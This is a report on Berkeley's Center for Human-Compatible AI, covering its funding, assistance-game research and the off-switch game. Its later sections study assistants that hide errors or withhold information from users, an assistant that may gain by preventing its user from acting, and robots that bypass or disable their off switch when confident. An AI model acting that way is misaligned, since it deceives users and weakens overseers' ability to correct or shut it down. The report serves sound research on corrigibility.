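# What Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI produced: its research, its book and its alumni

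## What the center is, what it set out to do and what it cost

Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, study how people can stay in charge of artificial intelligence that makes decisions at least as well as they do. They call this the problem of control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, launched the center in August 2016 and directs it. He was already well known as co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI. The executive director is Mark Nitzberg, a computer-vision specialist and former startup founder.

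The center is small. Four years after its launch, *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) listed nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, about 25 PhD students, a handful of postdocs and a staff of five. The center also has branches at Cornell and the University of Michigan. The Berkeley branch is within the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR) and shares its building, and several of the center's professors serve on BAIR's admissions committee.

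The center has no degree program. Its students enroll in ordinary Berkeley departments, mostly electrical engineering and computer science, under professors who often run their own labs. The center adds two weekly seminars, some graduate courses, interns for the students to mentor, an annual workshop and contact with people who share their concerns. It is therefore hard to say exactly which work and people belong to the center. A paper by Anca Dragan, one of the founding investigators, and a student may count as the work of the center, BAIR and Dragan's InterACT Lab. Russell's 2020 list of people whom the center or its professors trained even includes Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, who began a doctorate in 2012, four years before the center was founded.

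### Rewards, and ways of learning them

Much of the research concerns *reward functions*. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes and so defines an AI system's goal. Suppose the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner give it one point for every gram of dust it picks up. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot improves by trying different movements and doing more of whatever scores well. With enough practice, it may learn to tip its bin onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dust again, which raises its score without making the house any cleaner. The grams of dust were a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the clean house the owner wanted.

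*Inverse reinforcement learning* works in the other direction, inferring a reward function from behavior. The robot starts without a points system and watches the owner clean. The owner goes over the kitchen twice and stays out of the nursery in the early afternoon. The learning program then searches for a reward function that would explain this behavior, perhaps one that gives many points for removing crumbs and subtracts many for noise near a sleeping child. Several reward functions usually fit, however, and the owner may have skipped the nursery because it was already clean.

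In a third method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people watch pairs of short clips of the robot at work and pick the one they like better. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the robot then trains on that function by ordinary reinforcement learning. AI companies train chatbots this way, with written answers in place of clips. *Reward learning* refers to any method that infers a reward function from what people do, choose or correct.

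### The standard model and Russell's alternative

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the *standard model*. Designers write down an objective, assume it is complete and correct, and build a machine to pursue it, as with the dust-counting robot.

Russell objects that designers rarely get the objective right, and that the harm from getting it wrong grows with the machine's ability. A clumsy robot with a bad reward function makes a mess on the carpet. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity adviser's recommendation of the center to donors, says that people cannot predict the solutions a system more capable than they are will find, and that some of those solutions may do irreversible harm.

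Russell's present-day example is social media, where algorithms with the fixed objective of maximizing "engagement" choose what billions of people read. Russell says this has driven users toward extremes and eroded civility, but he cites no study there for that empirical claim. The objection to fixed objectives doesn't depend on the claim, though a reader who doubts it will probably find the problem less urgent.

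In place of the standard model Russell proposes three principles:

1. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior provides evidence about them.

The second principle is the main source of the robot's caution, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the vacuum robot finds a heap of papers under a desk and estimates a 70 percent chance that they are rubbish. Clearing away rubbish gains the owner 1 point, while destroying papers that the owner wanted loses 10. Vacuuming them up is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points on average, and leaving them is worth 0. If the robot asks first, the interruption subtracts 0.1 points, but the robot clears the papers only when they are rubbish, for an average of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 points. The robot therefore asks because it is uncertain,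 without having been programmed to be polite, provided that the owner answers truthfully and the robot's estimates are reasonable.

If the 70 percent were 100, asking would waste 0.1 points, so the robot would vacuum straight away. The standard model is this special case, in which the machine has no doubt about what the person wants, and so Russell calls the new model strictly more general. He also says that machines built on the three principles will let people switch them off and are, "under some conditions", provably beneficial. This claim depends heavily on those conditions, which belong to the mathematical version of the idea, the *assistance game*, in which a machine must serve a person whose preferences it does not know for certain.

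RLHF partly follows these principles. It takes human choices as evidence, as the third principle asks. But in its basic form, the learning stops once the program has fitted the reward function, and the machine then optimizes that fixed function. Russell wants the machine to keep learning about people's preferences from them while it is running.

### Two aims

The center aims to reorient AI research as a whole toward provably beneficial systems, and Russell did not want this work to become a specialty for a small group of safety researchers. The 2020 report describes a policy of sending papers to the most selective mainstream conferences so that the new model would become the normal approach there. By that measure, the center would succeed if AI developers largely gave up the standard model.

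The center's first big funder, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had a different aim. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains that it made the launch grant to establish AI safety research as a field and make the field easier to enter. It thought a center would give curious researchers a place to learn about the subject and perhaps make a career of it, and would give those already committed more time to work on it. It also expected a well-funded group at a major university to help the topic gain a place within machine learning at large. Open Philanthropy believed that successful attempts by philanthropists to build fields had very often involved new academic centers, though it was still investigating this.

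It was also betting on Russell himself. It knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it thought he was a good communicator.

The research agenda was loose at this stage. Open Philanthropy listed topics the center "may focus on", including inverse reinforcement learning from text and video, objectives that contain partly defined terms such as "health" and "death", and how human inconsistency makes it harder to determine what people value.

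The center could achieve one of these aims without the other. If dozens of capable people now work on AI safety because of the center but the standard model is unchanged, Open Philanthropy has got what it paid for even though Russell has failed.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 percent chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center's reputation reasonably good. The standard for quality was low, but the spending threshold was fairly demanding, since the grant itself averaged only $1.1 million a year.

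### The money

Open Philanthropy funded the center through two channels. It gave larger sums to the university and smaller ones to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires people and buys things on the center's behalf. It used BERI because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*.

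| Date | Paid to | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch of the center, over five years |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff for the center; BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| After August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Research by graduate students and postdocs, over two years |
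| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers, two years of other support |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| Probably February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns, over two years |
| **Total** | | **$20,695,846** | |

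Some of the dates are inferences. Open Philanthropy describes the $200,000 only as a supplement to the 2016 grant. When it announced the intern money, it referred to earlier support in February 2022, which fits the cluster. The table leaves out $250,000 in grants to BERI that were not specifically for the center.

The center was short of engineers and in-house computing power. In 2019, after talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy concluded that more engineering help would speed up the research. It later funded a computing cluster for the center.

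The renewal is more than half of the total. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates it to January 2021 and says it was for expanding research and student training. The three university grants in the table add up to $17.7 million, but EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's support at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The totals probably differ because Open Philanthropy updated the renewal amount in April 2024.

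The $20.7 million averages about $2 million a year over ten years. In 2016, Russell told Open Philanthropy that a fully funded center could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. Open Philanthropy's funding alone never came close to $7 million a year.

Russell's other funding before the launch was all for his own research and students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that money was already allocated, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without a large new grant.

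The next largest donor on record is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $779,000 from Tallinn for the center and $247,000 for BERI. CHAI (2020) thanked the fund for $799,000, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake. Andrew Critch, a part-time research scientist at the center, also helps with both BERI and the fund.

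The other sums are small. The EA Forum's tally lists a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, and CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) reports $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 from online donors. Little of the money came from government. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) notes that the center held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, with support from the National Science Foundation.

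### How it stands in late 2026

The five years of the 2021 grant ended around January 2026, and it is unclear who has funded the center since. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy listed no grant to the center later than the 2021 renewal. It did list $775,000 for Dragan's InterACT Lab and $2.6 million for computing in the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, another Berkeley professor. The center is also missing from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers most but not all of that year's recommendations. The center may be using unspent money, private gifts or a grant made after November 2025.

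The center is still active. It invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, held in June 2026 at Asilomar, on the California coast, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Russell's earliest attendance figure for these workshops is 30 people, in 2017. The subject matter has broadened too. The call for posters lists fifteen topics, from the safety of language models to AI governance, and assistance games share one of them with human-AI collaboration.

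The core looks about as big as before. In September 2026 CHAI's *Our People* page listed ten faculty members, seven research fellows and three staff, one of them on BERI's payroll. Two of the faculty members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, joined more recently and work mostly on health, inequality and social data. These counts are rough because the center does not keep the page up to date (one professor's entry still announces a move to Princeton in July 2018). Nitzberg is now also interim head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to the profile *Mark Nitzberg* on the website of FAR.AI, a research organization that one of the center's graduates founded.

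Founders Pledge says a center of this size can affect the world through research, field-building and thought leadership, and credits the center with significant success in all three. Its verdict is not independent of Open Philanthropy's, because it deferred on the technical work to Daniel Dewey, who had investigated four of the grants in the table for Open Philanthropy. But the three categories are sound. The center's ideas can appear in other people's papers and in the methods of AI companies. Through its public argument, above all Russell's book *Human Compatible*, the center can reach readers and governments who don't read technical papers. And the people it trains take what they learned into their next jobs, whether or not they still believe in the three principles.

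## Assistance games: a machine that does not know what its user wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the mathematical version of Russell's principles in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in June 2016, two months before the center launched. Their paper nevertheless lists the center among its funders. They named the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, but researchers now mostly say *assistance game*, a term that also covers later variants.

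"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning may infer that coffee is rewarding and start pursuing coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the permanent goal of getting the owner what she wants. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes she acts as she would with nobody watching. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and pointed out where she keeps the spare coffee, and if it asked what the steam button is for.

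### The definition

A CIRL game has two players, a person and a robot, and the following parts:

- *S*, the set of states the world can be in.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the robot.
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. Each value θ stands for one thing the person might want.
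- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions if the person's preference is θ.
- *P*₀, the probabilities of the starting state and of θ. Both players know them, and they are the robot's prior, its estimate before it has seen the person do anything.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

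At the start, θ is drawn at random and only the person sees it. At every step both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. They share a reward function, but the robot has to choose using only the states and actions it has seen. A solution is a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted total reward. In the earlier example of the vacuum robot and the heap of papers, θ would represent whether the papers are rubbish, and the prior would be 70 to 30.

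The definition does not require the person to teach or the robot to learn. They do so only because both receive more reward when the robot is better informed. This is the main difference from an earlier model, which Fern and three co-authors published in 2014 as *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In that model, a machine also helps someone whose goal it cannot see, but the person is part of the environment and has no reason to change her behavior for the machine's benefit.

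### One planner instead of two

Games in which two partners hold different private information are very hard to solve, because each partner has to allow for everything the other may have seen. Such problems are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the person knows from the start.

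Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both of them see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "chop tomatoes if you want soup, and spinach if you want salad". The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world. Their first theorem is that every CIRL game has an equivalent POMDP with |*S*| × |Θ| states, one for each combination of a world state and a possible preference. It follows that an optimal robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, rather than the whole history.

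The reduction lowers the computational complexity exponentially and lets researchers use existing POMDP algorithms, though POMDPs are also hard to solve. The coordinator is hypothetical. The calculation finds the best the person and the machine could do if they agreed on a strategy before the game began, but nobody can program the person to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such coordination "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies.

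### Paperclips and staples

Their main example shows why someone should act differently when a robot is learning from her. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

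The robot will learn nothing more after the person's move, so by a second theorem it should act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible, weighted by their probability. It therefore makes 90 staples if that average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. If the person ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because a paperclip and a staple together are worth only 1. A robot that expects this infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Her own work is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

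Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446, where her best choice switches. By symmetry, it switches again at 51/92, about 0.554. In the optimal solution she makes one of each between those values, whereas a person acting as if alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. This proves the paper's third theorem, that in some games expert behavior is not the best response to a robot that expects it.

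The theorem does not establish how much teaching helps. In this example, teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3.

The benefit was clearer in the paper's experiment, a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half the time, and then the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. Some squares are worth more than others, depending on 3 or 10 features whose weights only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights. The "expert" heads straight for the best area and stays there, while the instructive demonstrator also visits other good areas so that the robot learns about them. The robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning with both kinds of demonstration.

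Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights, and two measures of how far its inferences were from the truth. The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (F > 962, p < 0.0001), though no real person took part. It also helped if the robot expected the demonstrator to make some mistakes. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions for which the same path is best.

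### Signals that both sides understand

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) addressed the problem of matching strategies, using a more realistic model of the person. She is *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability that she picks an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the pair can expect afterward and β measures her reliability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she stops making mistakes. Because *Q* depends on what the robot will infer, she tends to choose actions that teach it what she wants. The robot interprets her actions as those of someone who knows that it is learning. The solution is a pair of strategies, hers for choosing actions and the robot's for interpreting them, that fit each other.

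In their kitchen example, the person wants soup but the robot starts out expecting salad. At one point she simply waits. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails to work out what she wants. The other robot infers that she wants soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would finish the right dish when there were four possible recipes:

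| Reliability of the person | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

CIRL has almost no advantage with a very erratic person. The person's and the machine's strategies may also fit together in several ways. Pressing a blue button can mean "fetch the blue object", but the reverse convention works equally well as long as both sides expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but the equations do not single it out.

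Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed to solve these games. Most of the computation had come from the coordinator's rules for the person, because each rule has to specify an action for every possible θ. Suppose there are six possible recipes in a kitchen, and each player can add one of two ingredients or do nothing. There are then 3⁶ = 729 rules for the person, and combining these with the robot's three actions gives 2,187 options at every step.

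The standard algorithm works backward from the end of the game. Its central step, the Bellman update, computes the value of acting now from the value of what comes later. Malik and colleagues noticed that at this step the algorithm already has the robot's planned reply to anything the person might do. Since the person knows θ, the algorithm can work out her best action directly and discard the other rules. This reduces the options from 2,187 to 3, and they proved that the solution is still optimal. The method also works for noisily rational people.

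With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the time needed from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds.

These faster solutions also made it possible to test how much the pair's success depends on how the person behaves. When the simulated person taught the machine, the pair made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time, even if she made mistakes. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was rational and about 40 percent if she was not. So it matters a good deal whether real people teach. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs that they do, but in a pilot study they call "very preliminary".

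### Cooking with real people

A larger study with real people looked at a related problem, a machine that wrongly predicts how its partner will behave. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The pair puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook and serves it for 20 points. Both players are given the goal, so this isn't strictly an assistance game. The machine's only uncertainty is about how its partner will play.

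Developers often train a game-playing program by *self-play*, in which it plays against copies of itself. Expecting a perfect opponent does little harm in chess, where the opponent's mistakes only help the program, but in a cooperative cooking game a partner's mistakes lose points for both players.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, used the recordings to build a simple model that imitated human play, and trained an agent to work with that model. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three agents: this one, a self-play agent, or an agent trained with a varied population of other agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the other two (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). It beat both in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better one in the remaining two. In one kitchen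 with two pots, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while their partner filled the bottom one.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do. Their agent also did less well where its model imitated people poorly, and a planning program with a slightly wrong model of its partner got stuck in loops.

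### AssistanceZero

Until recently, assistance games were tiny, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. They credit both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's with introducing assistance games. Open Philanthropy's grant to the center helped pay for the work. In their game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, the block-building video game, while an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, counting air. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

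Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it scored best by placing none. The best version built only 7 percent of the house, and it needed extra training signals to do so. One of these rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting.

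AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. The assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. It can handle so many possible goals because it estimates the block at each of the 1,100 positions instead of listing every possible house.

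Much of the work went into simulating the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated people predicted their actions well, but accumulated small errors and built too slowly. The model they chose combines imitation with search. After ten minutes it had finished 75 percent of a house, compared with 80 percent for real people and 41 percent for the matching imitation model.

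Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert, in varying order. They rated the human expert's helpfulness 4.0 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the imitator's 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke others like them.

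This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems. It does not show that assistance games beat RLHF, the method Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace, because the researchers did not test an RLHF assistant. Their reason is that RLHF suits the task badly, since a rater can hardly judge whether one step to the left was helpful. The imitator was a fairly weak comparison because it had only nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from. Building a house is also an unusually convenient goal, because each block is either right or wrong.

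Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. Each message would be an action, and θ would be a task description or a set of hidden tests for code. One language model would play the user and another would score the result. The assistant would then gain by asking questions when the task was unclear, and would gain less by fooling the user, because the user does not decide the score.

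*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026) describes a related system. It adapts assistance games to language-model assistants that decide when to ask for clarification, and it represents the user's possible intentions in ordinary language. In its tests, a program plays the user, but the assistant relies on a model of the user that differs from that program, so it can misjudge the user as a real assistant would.

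### The cost of planning

Assistance games still take a great deal of computation to solve in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026), from a Berkeley group that includes Russell, studies a game that repeats many times while the person's preference changes from round to round. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, joint strategies. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over enough rounds, the players' average reward is at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

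They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The guarantee is hard to apply to real users because the person must also follow an algorithm, which keeps recomputing a joint plan for both players. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the robot can learn what the person wants from a single action, so a short calculation gives the exact optimal strategy. Fernández Fisac, now at Princeton, also led the 2017 kitchen study.

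Their example shows how badly ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the alternative that takes less computation, can fail. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. An L-shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The person wants a different shape, which needs two at the side, and the robot gives this shape a probability of 0.3. She puts a block at the side, her only correct move. The robot calculates that someone who wanted the L would have done the same half the time, so its estimate rises from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*), here from 0.3 to 0.46. The L is still more likely, so the robot puts a block on top and completes it. If she had started with the top, the robot would have completed the L by adding a block at the side.

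If the robot's first estimate is below one third, she cannot stop it from building the wrong shape. A robot that expects her to teach does better, because someone who wanted the L would have made that clear by starting with the top.

Some alignment researchers distrust robots of this second kind because these robots may misread people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such robots respond more to what people do, whether or not those people are trying to teach, and so leave them with more control. This reply is convincing for the blocks, but Malik and colleagues' success rates for people who do not teach suggest that a wrong model of the person can still hurt the robot's performance.

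### Assistants that hide things

In CIRL both players see the whole state of the world, which is rarely true of someone using software. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Finding the best pair of policies then becomes NEXP-hard in general, so the computational advantage of the 2016 reduction is lost. The researchers ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goals would ever keep information from her. By their definition, an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effects and given her more information.

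The optimal assistant sometimes reveals its own failures. Suppose it installs a program on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the program works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, she can't tell whether the installation worked, so she should not run the experiment, and she gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and she gets 0.5 on average. By contrast, Lang and colleagues had shown in 2024 that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

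In other cases, the optimal assistant interferes. Suppose a person asks which versions of a program are available, and the assistant has information about which ones will work with her other software but no way to tell her. It does best to delete the incompatible ones from the list. The assistant may also interfere to learn her preferences. If she is choosing between two similar computers, it can make them look like different kinds and see which kind she picks.

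The assistant may also hide information from its user because she makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings, where the worse one is worth 0 points and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can give her a full manual, which shows her which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which shows her only which is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 and reads the manual, she chooses correctly 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9 percent of the time when it is 7, and earns 3.86 points on average. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, so she picks it 98 percent of the time and earns 3.93 points on average. The assistant therefore withholds the manual. However, the gain is less than 2 percent, and it comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less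 is at stake.

The first two incentives disappear if the person and the assistant can exchange messages freely. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time and people misunderstand them. Whether deleting versions counts as interference also depends partly on the definition. If the user knows that the assistant removes whatever won't work, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged this way, by the assistant's whole policy, there is always an optimal solution without it, provided that the person also plays her part in that solution. A user who doesn't know the policy is worse off, since she cannot tell a helpful deletion from a harmful one.

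### More than one person

CIRL models only one person, but most machines affect many. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences and tries to maximize the sum of their rewards. People then have a reason to mislead it. For example, a robot might set the heating to the average of the temperatures two housemates seem to want. If they actually want 18 and 22 degrees, the second can act as though she wants 26 and bring the average to 22.

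Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that no design removes this problem in general. Any non-random procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting what they want.

The proposed solution is to have people first do some work for their own benefit, while the robot learns from what they choose to do. Anyone who fakes a preference must then spend effort on things she does not value. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a sequel also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that people's work reveals their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through it. This condition becomes harder to meet as machines do more of the work, as in the paperclip example, where the person makes 2 of the 92 items.

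## The off-switch result and the dispute over it

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors tried to get this behavior by adjusting the machine's goal, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

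Three months after the center launched, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an assistance game can give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The center helped fund the work, and Russell later called the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control".

### Why the robot waits

In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's payoff is whatever she receives, and it has three options:

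- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch. This is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when *U* is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting is then worth max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. Whatever *U* turns out to be, this is at least as much as *U* and at least as much as 0, so the same is true on average:

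E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without consulting her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure she will approve gains a little by waiting.

Russell illustrates this with a hotel booking, an example that Neth later used against the theorem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, and assigns equal probability to every value of *U* between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she will approve with 60 percent probability, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from her veto, which removes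 a 40 percent chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

The argument works only if the robot treats her decision as evidence about *U*. If lightning sometimes hit the switch, the robot would learn nothing about *U* from the strike and would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

### How good her judgment has to be

The owner might instead give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the booking is good or bad. If she were always wrong, she would refuse every good booking and approve every bad one, so waiting would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is therefore worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. Once *e* passes about 0.31, waiting is worth less than 10 and the assistant books without asking.

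How much error the robot should tolerate depends on what it believes. If it thinks *U* lies between 5 and 15, it is already sure that the booking is good. A perfect overseer would always approve, so waiting is worth 10, the same as acting. The only mistake she can make is to refuse, which reduces the value of waiting to 10(1 − *e*). Any error therefore makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly prove that, for a robot certain of *U*, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

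The same arithmetic gives a general rule for errors of this kind. Let *G* be E[max(*U*, 0)], the expected benefit from good outcomes, and *L* be E[max(−*U*, 0)], the expected harm from bad ones. The robot should wait as long as *e* is below min(*G*, *L*)/(*G* + *L*). In the hotel example, *G* is 18 and *L* is 8, so the threshold is 8/26. If the robot expects almost no harm, the threshold is close to zero, and the robot should wait only if *e* is very small.

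Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyzed a noisily rational person of this sort. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the robot act, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better for her. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her interventions, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the expected loss from her interventions if they were random. The paper's example of a case where the second term outweighs the first is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's judgment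 is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the robot might have and to other kinds of human irrationality. The robot's choice still essentially depends on how much it trusts its own decision and the human's.

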